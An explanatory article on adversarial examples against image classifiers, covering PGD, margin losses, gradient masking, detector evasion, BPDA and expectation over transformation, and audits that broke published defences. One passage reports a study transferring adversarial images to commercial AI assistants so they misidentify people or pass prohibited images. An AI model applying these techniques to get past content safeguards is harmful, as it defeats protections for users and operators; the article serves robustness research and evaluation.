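# Do defences against adversarial examples survive adaptive white-box attacks? Regularisers, reference models and how robustness is tested

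## Adversarial examples, white-box attackers and adaptive attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. Usually the input is a photograph that a classifier labels correctly until an attacker shifts the pixel values by amounts a person would barely notice. Researchers fooled simple spam filters this way as early as 2004, according to a survey of attacks by NIST (2025), the US standards agency. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after finding such inputs for every neural network they studied.

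Adversarial examples have little in common with ordinary noise. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and the model still labelled about half of them correctly. Changes roughly a sixteenth as large, chosen to make the model fail, reduced its accuracy to zero.

Many researchers have since proposed defences. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) observed that most of these proposals soon turned out to be wrong. The usual reason was that researchers had tested their defences against attacks that were too weak.

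### The budget and the threat model

Much of the evidence on defences comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255. The perturbation budget, ε, is the most an attacker may change any one of these numbers. At the common setting of 8/255, the attacker may raise or lower every number by up to 8, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. Each number then has up to 17 possible values, which gives roughly 10^3,780 permitted images around a single photograph, too many to check one by one.

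A budget of this kind limits the largest change to any one number, known as the L∞ norm or max-norm. Two other common measures are L2, the straight-line distance between two images, and L0, the count of altered pixels. Carlini and Wagner (2016) built attacks for all three in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* and conceded that none matches human perception perfectly.

The budget is part of the threat model, which sets out the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows and what the attacker may change. The goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. An attacker with no limits, for example, could swap in a different photograph. Attacks must also stay within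 the threat model to refute a claim. If a defence is claimed to be robust only to small L2 changes, an L∞ attack that exceeds the L2 limit may be informative, but it does not refute that claim.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation of why such small changes matter. It starts from a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every input by ε in the direction that increases the output, the effects add up. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the output rises by ε·m·n, which is about 96m for a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and if the weights are all similar in size, the typical total is less than 2m. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear around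 a given input for the same arithmetic to apply.

### How an attacker finds the change

The last layer of a classifier produces one score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, which people read as probabilities. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. For a photograph of a cat, the loss is about 0.1 if the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gives "cat" 0.01.

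Training calculates whether a small increase in each of the network's weights would raise or lower the loss, then adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. An attacker can run the same calculation on the image while holding the weights fixed. The result is the input gradient, a list of slopes with one for each of the 3,072 input numbers. Goodfellow and colleagues used this gradient in the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that moves every input number by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

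Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. For a max-norm budget the update is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

where xₜ is the image after t steps, y the correct label, L the loss and ∇ₓL the input gradient. (The attacker is climbing the loss here; "descent" is a leftover from the usual convention.) The step size α fixes how far each number moves per step, and Mądry and colleagues used 2 on the 0–255 scale. Only the sign of each slope matters, because under the max-norm the steepest permitted move takes every number the full distance. The symbol Π stands for the projection: after each step, any number that has drifted more than ε from its original value goes back to the edge of the budget, and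 any value outside the valid pixel range goes back inside it.

The attacker starts from a random point within the budget, since the gradient at the original image may point in an unhelpful direction. The attacker usually also repeats the whole run from several random points, and counts the attack as successful if any run fools the network. These repeats, called restarts, can noticeably lower the measured accuracy. On a network trained to resist attack on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD from one start, 90.4% with 20 restarts, and 89.3% with 20 restarts of 100 steps each.

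The choice of loss matters too. When a network is very confident, the softmax output is nearly flat, so the cross-entropy gradient almost vanishes and gives the attacker little to follow. Carlini and Wagner measured this for a loss computed after the softmax: the average slope was about one millionth at the original image and one half at the nearest adversarial example. The alternative is a margin loss, computed directly on the logits:

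z_y − max over j ≠ y of z_j

The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the wrong ones. It is negative exactly when the classifier errs, so the attacker tries to lower it. Logits change roughly linearly along the path from an image to its adversarial counterpart, which makes a margin on the logits easier to optimise. In Carlini and Wagner's comparison on MNIST, with randomly chosen target classes, attacks using this margin succeeded on all 1,000 test cases. Attacks using the same margin on the probabilities succeeded on 44% to 74%, depending on the method used to keep pixels in the valid range. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist PGD, however, Mądry and colleagues found the margin loss very slightly weaker than cross-entropy (the network's accuracy under attack was 46.8% against 45.8%), so a careful attacker tries both.

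Carlini and Wagner also posed the problem differently. PGD fixes a budget and looks for an error inside it, whereas their attack looks for the nearest error, however far away it is. They minimise

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

where δ is the change to the image x, ‖δ‖ is its size, and f is a targeted version of the margin that reaches zero once the target class has caught up with the best of the others. The constant c sets the trade between the two terms. If it is too small, the image hardly moves and the attack fails; if it is too large, the attacker reaches an error by a wasteful route. So they run a binary search, 20 rounds of it, for the smallest c that still works. The result is a distance for each image, which shows how close the nearest error they could find lies.

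### What the attacker knows

All these methods need the gradient, and hence the network's weights. A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and read the outputs. If a service returns confidence scores, a black-box attacker can estimate gradients from them by trying different inputs. An attack is still possible if the service returns only the final label, but it takes more queries. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) describes another black-box method, in which the attacker trains a surrogate model on labels obtained from the target, attacks the surrogate with full knowledge of it, and then uses the resulting inputs against the target.

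Carlini and colleagues argue that defenders should assume the white-box case. They base this on Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. Defenders may still keep small secrets if they can replace them easily and nobody can extract them by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for every input meet these conditions, but a fixed vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction.

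An attacker can know a model's weights without using knowledge of its defence. In a static attack, the attacker runs a ready-made procedure, such as PGD with its default settings, on any model. In an adaptive attack, the attacker first studies the finished defence and then designs the attack around it. For example, a defence might round pixel values coarsely before they reach the network. The rounding step has zero slope almost everywhere, so plain PGD stalls even when the attacker knows every weight. This is called gradient masking, in which the gradients are misleading although adversarial examples still exist. An adaptive attacker can instead compute the gradient as if the rounding step were absent. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes this substitution as often effective. NIST's definition of a white-box attack reasonably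 includes adaptive attacks, but it can obscure the difference in practice, because a paper may report "white-box PGD" without having tested any adaptive attack.

### Training against the attack

If attackers can generate adversarial examples cheaply, defenders can train on them. Goodfellow and colleagues did so with the one-step attack, giving equal weight to clean and altered digits, and the error rate on one-step adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues put the idea in its general form, a min-max problem:

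min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and E for the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the permitted change that raises the loss most, and the defender solves the outer minimisation by finding weights that keep this worst-case loss small. In practice, the defender runs PGD on each batch of training images, then updates the weights on the altered images instead of the clean ones. With seven PGD steps, this takes roughly eight passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training.

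The scheme depends on the inner step, because if the attack used in training misses the worst inputs, the network learns to resist only the inputs that attack finds. Madry and colleagues saw this with the one-step attack at larger budgets, where the resulting networks showed no robustness to PGD. They had better evidence for PGD. When they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other method relying only on gradients would do much better, but granted that there might be isolated worse points that such methods don't reach.

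Their CIFAR-10 network, trained this way at 8/255, classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% for an ordinarily trained network of the same kind. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty.

### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

Those last three figures describe one network, which has a single true robust accuracy, the share of test images for which no permitted change causes an error. None of the three need equal it. A successful attack shows that the network is not robust on that image, but when an attack fails, a better one may still succeed. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A lower bound requires a proof, known as a certificate, that no change within the budget alters the network's answer. If an attack fools the network on 54 of 100 photographs and a proof covers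 20, the true figure lies between 20% and 46%, and only a stronger attack or a stronger proof can narrow that range.

This makes robustness hard to measure. Ordinary test accuracy has sampling error, which shrinks as the test set grows. A weak attack introduces an error that always makes the model look more robust than it is, and testing on more images doesn't reduce it. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines "obscurity" as the true worst-case loss minus the loss that a particular attack achieves. A high score can come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

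Carlini and Wagner had already broken defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. The defence had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but their new attacks succeeded on every image they tried. Distillation had made adversarial examples harder to find with the older methods but had hardly moved them. Testers now routinely run several attacks, as the standard ensemble AutoAttack does, and count an image as robust only if it withstands all of them. The result is still an upper bound on the model's robustness.

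### Who attacks like this?

Security is the obvious reason to test the worst case, but Carlini and colleagues give two more that hold even if no criminal ever mounts a gradient-based attack. The first is reliability. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion, whereas a deliberate search may find it quickly. The second is scientific. Classifiers that match people on ordinary photographs fail on changes that people ignore, so what they have learned differs from what people use.

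The security reason faces a serious objection. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argued that real attackers use simple tactics and that security practitioners have therefore not prioritised these defences. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion detection systems, where outsiders can't access the deployed model's gradients or readily query it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) adds that academics staged some of the supposed real-world cases without malice. The small perturbation budget is also open to doubt. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) looked for a real product where an attacker needed an indistinguishable change and found none, since an attacker who can't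 succeed with a tiny change is usually free to make a bigger one.

Attackers do evade detectors in practice. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) cites over 9,000 phishing sites that got past a commercial detector, though the attackers may have relied more on domain knowledge than on optimisation. Lacking gradients need not change the attack much. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) models the gradient-free attacker as running the same search but picking candidate changes at random.

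The better reply is that anyone who downloads a model with openly released weights has white-box access to it. Closed models can be attacked through transfer, because adversarial examples made for one model tend to fool others. Szegedy and colleagues saw this from the start, although the effect was uneven. Examples made for one MNIST model produced error rates from 2% to 87% on others. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, ran plain PGD on public versions of CLIP, a model that links images with text, and sent the altered images to commercial systems including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts to make six such models misidentify people or let prohibited images through, between 22% and 100% succeeded, depending on the model and the task. The same researchers acknowledge that adversarial examples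 had until then remained mostly "a theoretical curiosity".

So the gap between laboratory and real attackers has narrowed, at least for image models, but it hasn't closed. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that query-based attacks do worse against commercial cloud services than published success rates suggest. Adversarial examples made on another model also work less well when the target has been adversarially trained. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network with examples made on an independently trained copy, its accuracy was 64.2%. With examples from a copy trained only on clean images, it was 86.0%, barely below its accuracy on clean images. Testing with the second set alone would have made the network look almost perfectly robust, even though a white-box attacker could bring its accuracy below 46%.

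## What an extra loss term changes for the attacker

A regulariser is a term added to the training loss to favour some property, such as similar outputs on clean and altered images. An attacker can usually ignore it once training has ended. A check in the deployed system runs on every input and may reject or alter it, so an attacker has to get past the check every time.

### Terms that exist only during training

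Training with a regulariser R means solving

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) + λ·R(θ, x) ]

where λ sets how much R counts. The defender then deploys the weights θ and throws R away. From that point, an altered image within the budget is an adversarial example if the network gives some wrong class a higher logit than the correct one. R appears nowhere in that condition. The same holds for a reference model that only guides the training, since the attacker faces the finished network alone.

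A regulariser can improve robustness only by changing the weights so that the decision boundary (the surface where two classes tie) moves further from the images. It can also change the weights in a way that leaves the boundary where it was but makes the gradients less useful to the attacker, and either change raises accuracy under PGD.

A linear model shows the difference. Suppose that the margin on the logits, m(x), changes linearly around an image, with weights w. As in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument, the attacker does most damage by moving every input number by the full ε, which gives

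min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of m(x + δ) = m(x) − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. (This ignores the limits of the valid pixel range.) The image is safe as long as m(x) is larger than ε‖w‖₁, which makes m(x)/‖w‖₁ the distance to the boundary. A regulariser has made the image harder to attack only if it raised that ratio. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives a margin 100 times as large, but it does the same to ‖w‖₁, and the boundary stays put.

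### How a gradient disappears

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found that some defences mask gradients by design, because they include a step with no usable gradient, add randomness, or chain so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. A network can also learn to mask gradients during training, which is the concern with regularisers.

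The weak cross-entropy gradient of a very confident network is a matter of plain arithmetic. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, start from the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which one can write as

∇ₓL = Σ over i ≠ y of pᵢ · ∇ₓ(zᵢ − z_y)

Here pᵢ is the probability of wrong class i. Each term is pᵢ multiplied by a direction useful to the attacker, the one that raises class i relative to the correct class. If all the pᵢ are tiny, the gradient is tiny too.

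Suppose, as an invented example, that there are ten classes, and the correct class has logit 0 while the other nine have −200. Each wrong class then has a probability of about e^−200, or roughly 10^−87. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10^−45, so the computer rounds the whole gradient to zero. PGD takes the sign of zero, which is zero, and never leaves its starting point.

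Suppose the margin in this example is linear with ‖w‖₁ = 10,000, for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. At ε = 8/255, the attacker can lower the margin by up to 314, from 200 to −114, which changes the answer. PGD's random start shifts the margin by only about 3 if the weights are similar in size. If the attacker uses the margin as the loss, the gradient is w, however small the probabilities are. Starting from the original image, each step of 2/255 lowers the margin by 78, and the third step changes the class.

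If ‖w‖₁ is 5,000 instead, the margin can fall by at most 157, so it never drops below 43 and no permitted change fools the network. The cross-entropy gradient is zero here too. A tester who runs only PGD with cross-entropy would therefore record both networks as robust on this image, although only the second one is.

Rounding can weaken a cross-entropy attack well before the gradient vanishes. In 32-bit arithmetic, the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1 once its logit exceeds a single rival's by about 17. Software that computes the gradient with respect to the correct class's logit as p_y − 1 then gets zero, so the attack still raises the rival's logit but no longer lowers the correct one. Yu and colleagues identify this kind of rounding, along with underflow to zero, as a main reason why cross-entropy attacks overestimate robustness.

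Dividing the logits by a constant often restores the gradient. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) points out that rescaling changes neither the classifier's decisions nor its adversarial examples, but PGD may get stuck at one scale and not at another. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) shows this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every component of the input gradient was zero until the testers divided the logits. PGD then gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

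Yu and colleagues scale the logits separately for each image, multiplying them by c = t/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the two highest logits. The main part of the gradient then carries the factor c(1 − p_y), where p_y is the softmax probability of the true class. Increasing c also pushes p_y closer to 1, which shrinks 1 − p_y, so a larger scale can weaken the gradient. With only two classes, the factor is largest at t ≈ 1.28, so the best scale brings the gap to about 1.28 whatever its original size. In their tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, attacks using a loss scaled this way were stronger than those using cross-entropy or the margin loss.

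Rescaling the logits isn't always enough. While breaking thirteen published defences, Tramèr and colleagues found a CIFAR-10 network whose top logit was near 0 and whose others were near −200, much as in the invented example. Dividing the logits lowered its accuracy under attack only from 24% to 18%. The network computed a list of features for each image and picked the class whose fixed reference point was nearest. When the attackers dropped cross-entropy and pushed the features directly towards a wrong class's point, accuracy fell below 0.5%.

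### Checks that run on every input

When a defence adds a detector, a successful adversarial image must both be misclassified and pass the detector. For a given classifier, a detector can therefore reduce the number of images that work but not increase it, though it also rejects some clean images. A denoiser, which cleans up each image before classification, replaces the classifier f(x) with f(r(x)), where r is the cleaning step. This new function has its own adversarial examples, and it may have more or fewer of them than f.

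In either case the check is part of the target. The usual way to include a detector is a joint objective:

maximise L(x′, y) − β·P(x′), with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

P is a penalty that grows as the detector comes closer to rejecting the image, and β sets the trade-off between fooling the classifier and passing the detector. β is hard to choose. In the invented example below, L is how far the highest-scoring wrong class is ahead of the correct one, and the detector rejects any image whose penalty exceeds 1.

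| Altered image | Lead of wrong class | Penalty | Score at β = 1 | Score at β = 3 | Score at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified, rejected | 10 | 5 | 5 | −5 | −40 |
| Misclassified, accepted | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.4 | −7 |
| Classified correctly, accepted | −3 | 0.1 | −3.1 | −3.3 | −4 |

Only the image in the middle row is a successful attack, and it has the highest score only when β is between about 2.1 and 5.7. If β is smaller, the search settles on an image that the detector rejects, and if β is larger, it settles on one that the classifier still labels correctly. There may also be no β that works. If the leads in the last two rows were 0.5 and −1, the middle image would still be a successful attack, but no β would give it the highest score.

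Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. Maximising an inconsistent loss can fail even with a perfect optimiser. This differs from gradient masking, where the loss may be suitable but the optimiser can't maximise it. Strictly speaking, even plain cross-entropy is inconsistent. Suppose the network assigns one altered image a probability of 0.40 for the correct class and 0.30 for each of two wrong classes, and assigns another 0.45 for the correct class and 0.50 for one wrong class. The loss is higher on the first image (0.92 against 0.80), but the network misclassifies only the second. Minimising the margin avoids this problem, because the minimum is negative whenever an adversarial example exists.

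An inconsistent loss weakened the original attack on one of the thirteen defences. The defence paired a classifier with a separate detector for each class, and accepted an image only if the detector for the predicted class did. The original adaptive attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among all the wrong classes' detectors. It could therefore waste effort raising the "ship" detector's score while the classifier predicted "dog". Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong class, pushed the classifier towards it, raised that class's detector score, and repeated this for every wrong class. Accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%. They also found that an inconsistent loss can be good enough. Against three networks that decided by majority vote, they attacked the average of the three outputs, and accuracy dropped to 1.5%.

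Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call the typical failure of a joint objective "perturbation waste", in which the attack satisfies one condition by a wide margin but misses the other. They add that a single value of β may not suit both the beginning and the end of the search. Their method drops β. At each step, the attacker changes the image to fool the classifier if it doesn't already, and to fool the detector if it does. Since the two gradients often point in opposite directions, a refined version removes from each step the part that would undo progress on the other goal.

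They tried both versions on a detector whose designers had reported a 2% attack success rate. With the detector set to reject 5% of clean images, both versions succeeded more than 99% of the time. With it set to reject half, the simple version succeeded 50.5% of the time and the refined one 93%.

Another way to avoid β is to treat "rejected" as one more class. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives this class the logit (d + 1) · max zⱼ, where d is the detector's score. If the top logit is positive, "rejected" wins whenever d is above zero. An ordinary attack can then target any wrong class other than "rejected". Fewer than 7% of the images made this way fooled both the classifier and the detector. But the paper suggests that the combined model probably gave the attack a weaker gradient, so gradient masking may partly explain the low figure.

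### The reconstruction penalty

A common choice of P comes from defences that rebuild the image. In *DARCCC*, Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018) used a capsule network, in which a separate group of neurons describes each class, and trained a second network to redraw the input from the predicted class's group. If the classifier mistakes a 4 for a 9, the redrawn digit looks like a 9 and lies far from the input. The detector rejects any image whose distance from its redrawn version exceeds a threshold, set so that 5% of clean images are rejected. To attack their own detector, they added this distance to the attacker's objective as a penalty.

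Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, tested the penalty more fully. They found that alternating between a step on the classifier loss and a step on the distance penalty made a stronger attack than combining the two in a single weighted sum. They also tuned β for each model and dataset. On MNIST, plain PGD turned 86% of digits into a chosen wrong class, but the detector caught all of them. With the penalty, only 50.7% reached the chosen class, but 33.7% of all the digits did so undetected. On photographs of house numbers, 79.2% reached the chosen class undetected.

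Frosst and colleagues observed that a penalty heavy enough to avoid detection often made misclassification impossible. This could reflect real robustness or a penalty weight, β, that was too large. Many of the images that succeeded against the capsule network had come to resemble the target class, so a person might have misread them too, which favours robustness. On the other hand, Qin and colleagues' attack keeps reducing the distance even after the image has passed the detector, and Bryniarski and colleagues later removed this kind of wasted effort.

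The penalty makes less sense against a denoiser, which rejects nothing. The attacker only needs f(r(x′)) to be wrong. A penalty on the distance between r(x′) and x′ steers the search towards images that the denoiser leaves alone, but an attack can also succeed when the denoiser changes the image a good deal and the result is still misclassified. The direct method is to attack the whole chain. If the denoiser has no usable slope, the attacker can treat it like the pixel rounding described earlier and leave it out of the gradient. Athalye and colleagues do this by taking the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image:

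∇ₓ f(r(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at r(x)

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) works when a denoiser's output is close to its input. If the denoiser is random, the attacker also averages the gradient over many runs.

*Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics* (Srinivasan, Marban and colleagues, 2018) compared these attacks on a random denoiser for MNIST. Accuracy was 94.2% under plain PGD and 92.7% with the reconstruction penalty. BPDA lowered it to 84.7%, and BPDA with averaging over the randomness lowered it to 82.5%. When the same denoiser protected an adversarially trained network, the attack with the penalty was slightly stronger than BPDA alone, leaving accuracy at 93.5% compared with 94.7%. BPDA with averaging was again the strongest attack, at 91.5%.

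### Should an attacker copy the training regulariser?

Tramèr and colleagues advise attackers to target the full defence and to avoid additional loss terms unless they are necessary. An extra term can help even when it is a regulariser that the defender has discarded, which looks like the clearest case of an unnecessary term. Raju and Lipasti (2019), in *BlurNet*, added one to their attack and broke one of their own models far more often.

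The regularisers were meant to protect a traffic-sign classifier from stickers that make it misread a stop sign as another sign. They encouraged smooth outputs from the network's first layer. Total variation penalises differences between neighbouring values, and the two Tikhonov penalties suppress rapid changes in other ways. The adaptive attack added each model's own regulariser to the attacker's loss. The table gives attack success rates for whichever wrong sign was easiest to produce. Without any defence, the rate was 90%.

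| Regulariser used in training | Original attack | With the regulariser added |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation, weight 10⁻⁴ | 17.5% | 20% |
| Total variation, weight 10⁻⁵ | 30% | 25% |
| Tikhonov, high-frequency | 10% | 47.5% |
| Tikhonov, pseudoinverse | 35% | 45% |

Raju and Lipasti describe the high-frequency model's loss of robustness as nearly 30%, but by their own figures the loss is 37.5 points. They conclude that total variation is the truly robust choice, with attack success "capped at 20%".

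The deployed network is the same in both columns, so the added term can't have created new adversarial examples, only changed where the attack searched for them. If both attacks followed the same rules, the original one missed at least 15 of the 40 test images for the wrong sign behind the 47.5% figure, and its 10% success rate mostly reflected the attack's weakness. That is a fairly big assumption, because Raju and Lipasti remark that their adaptive attacks step outside the sticker threat model. Larger changes to the images don't explain the higher success rate, since the average change was smaller with the added term (0.147 of the image's size, compared with 0.214).

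The same trick may have done so little against total variation because the added penalty was too heavy. The average change in that attack shrank from 0.224 of the image's size to 0.044, which suggests that the attack hardly altered the sign. The regulariser could also have really moved the boundary for stickers. Raju and Lipasti tried giving the added term an adjustable weight, but dropped the idea because the attack got worse. A thorough search over weights would include 1, so it shouldn't do worse than a fixed weight of 1. Their search was therefore probably too narrow to show which explanation is right.

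The differences are also small. With 40 test images, the rise from 17.5% to 20% is one stop sign, and the fall from 30% to 25% is two. A better attack might also exceed 20%.

None of this really contradicts Tramèr and colleagues. The definition of a successful attack should not include a discarded regulariser, but the regulariser may still help a search that has got stuck. An attacker can run the attack with and without it and keep the better result for each image, at the expense only of computing time. If the extra term helps a lot, the original attack was too weak, and the tester should try a margin loss and more restarts before believing either number. Raju and Lipasti also ran ordinary PGD, allowing changes of up to 8/255 to any pixel, and it fooled all their models 100% of the time.

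## Re-attacks on published defences

Designers who test their own defence have little reason to keep looking once their attacks fail. Much of the best evidence comes instead from audits, in which other researchers attack published defences again. Four large audits from 2017 to 2022 covered 41 defences in total. Against 39 of them, the attackers did better than the designers had said was possible. The exceptions were adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues proposed it, and a variant of it.

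The 41 defences weren't chosen at random, so the 39 failures don't give a failure rate for defences in general. The first audit covered the earliest papers on detecting adversarial examples, and the second covered nearly all the relevant defences from one conference. The other two chose defences to cover a range of ideas. Three of the four audits also share an author, Nicholas Carlini.

### Ten detectors

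By 2017 several groups had switched from trying to classify adversarial examples correctly to trying to detect and reject them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) used MNIST and CIFAR-10 to test the ten methods proposed in the first seven papers on detection. Code for seven of the methods was not available, even on request, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt those from the papers.

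They considered three attackers. The first didn't know that a detector existed, the second knew everything about it, and the third knew how it worked and how it was trained but had neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. Every attack aimed at a particular wrong class and looked for the smallest L2 change to the image, so a good detector forces the attacker to make a larger change.

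Six of the ten defences were much weaker than believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them. One detector, which took its input from the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of adversarial examples from two older attacks. Against Carlini and Wagner's own attack, it caught 81% and also rejected 28% of clean images.

Two methods for MNIST trained a network to recognise adversarial examples, and both caught at least 98% of the images from an attacker unaware of the detector. An attacker who knew about the detector evaded both every time, and had to change the images only about 10% more than without a defence (average L2 distances of 2.26 and 2.31, compared with 2.05). Blurring each image before classification did not improve robustness, because the attacker can include the blur in the gradient as one more layer.

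Another detector worked because of a quirk in the MNIST digit images. It used principal components, the directions in which a set of images varies, ranked from most variation to least. Adversarial digits put unusual weight on the lowest-ranked components. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the image borders, where pixels are almost always pure black in clean images but not quite black in adversarial ones. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, and an attacker could avoid detection on MNIST by not changing those components.

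The hardest detector to beat used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. It ran each image through the network 30 times and rejected it if the answers varied too much. Carlini and Wagner first added this variation to the attack's objective, but the detector still caught 60% of the images. They then left the detector out of the objective and looked for an image that the network would assign to the target class whichever parts were switched off, since the answers would then vary little. This succeeded 98% of the time, but on CIFAR-10 it took about five times as much change to the image, and on MNIST the average distance from the original rose to 3.68, close to what a person would notice. They called this detector the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken".

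### Nine defences and three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Athalye and colleagues audited nine methods accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. One of the nine was meant as a way to characterise adversarial examples, not as a defence. They left out two papers with proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. Their attacker knew the network, its weights, the defence and how the defence drew its random numbers, but not the numbers themselves. They tested each defence with the perturbation budget its designers had chosen.

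Seven of the nine relied on gradient masking built into their design. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly. They call such gradients obfuscated, and name three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence contains a step without a usable slope or because the arithmetic is unstable.
- Stochastic gradients depend on random numbers, so the gradient for one draw is a poor guide to the next.
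- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long chains of computation, in which the slopes multiply. A hundred steps with a slope of 0.5 each give about 10^−30, and a hundred with a slope of 2 give about 10^30.

**Backward-pass approximation.** The remedy for shattered gradients is BPDA, which attackers often use in its simplest form to skip a denoiser. The general version works on any layer. Computing a gradient takes two passes through the network. The forward pass calculates the output layer by layer, and the backward pass works from the loss back to the image, using the slope of each layer on the way. The attacker then proceeds as follows:

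1. Find the layer f that has no usable slope.
2. Choose a smooth function g that gives roughly the same output as f.
3. Run the forward pass with the real f, so that the loss is the real defence's loss.
4. Run the backward pass with the slope of g in place of the slope of f.
5. Take a PGD step with the resulting gradient, and repeat.

Using the approximation g in both the forward and backward passes works far worse than using it only in the backward pass, as BPDA does, and against one defence it didn't work at all. BPDA's gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps.

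Thermometer encoding is a good example. It turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it exceeds 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.6. Raising the pixel to 0.67 leaves the code unchanged, so the slope is zero. Athalye and colleagues replaced entry k, on the backward pass only, with

min( max(x − k/10, 0), 1 )

For a pixel of 0.66, this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and then four zeros. Rounding every entry up recovers the original code. The first six entries now rise with the pixel value, so the gradient can pass through them to the pixel.

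The designers tested these codes with their own white-box attack and measured 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. BPDA reduced this to 0%. With adversarial training added to the encoding, the designers reported 80%. BPDA reduced that to 30%, well below the 47% that the same audit measured for adversarial training alone, because the network had trained only against the designers' weaker attack. The original paper already contained a warning sign, since adversarial examples made on a different model had reduced accuracy from 80% to 67%, and an attacker who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't.

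**Averaging over randomness.** For stochastic gradients the remedy is expectation over transformation, or EOT. Suppose that the defence applies a random transformation t to each image before classifying it. The attacker wants an image that fails for most values of t, and so maximises the average loss. Because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients,

∇ₓ E[ L(f(t(x)), y) ] ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇ₓ L(f(tᵢ(x)), y)

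where the sum runs over k random transformations. At each step the attacker draws k transformations, computes a gradient for each, averages them and moves the image once. The next step uses fresh draws. The noise in the average shrinks with the square root of k, so 100 draws reduce it to a tenth, for 100 times the computation.

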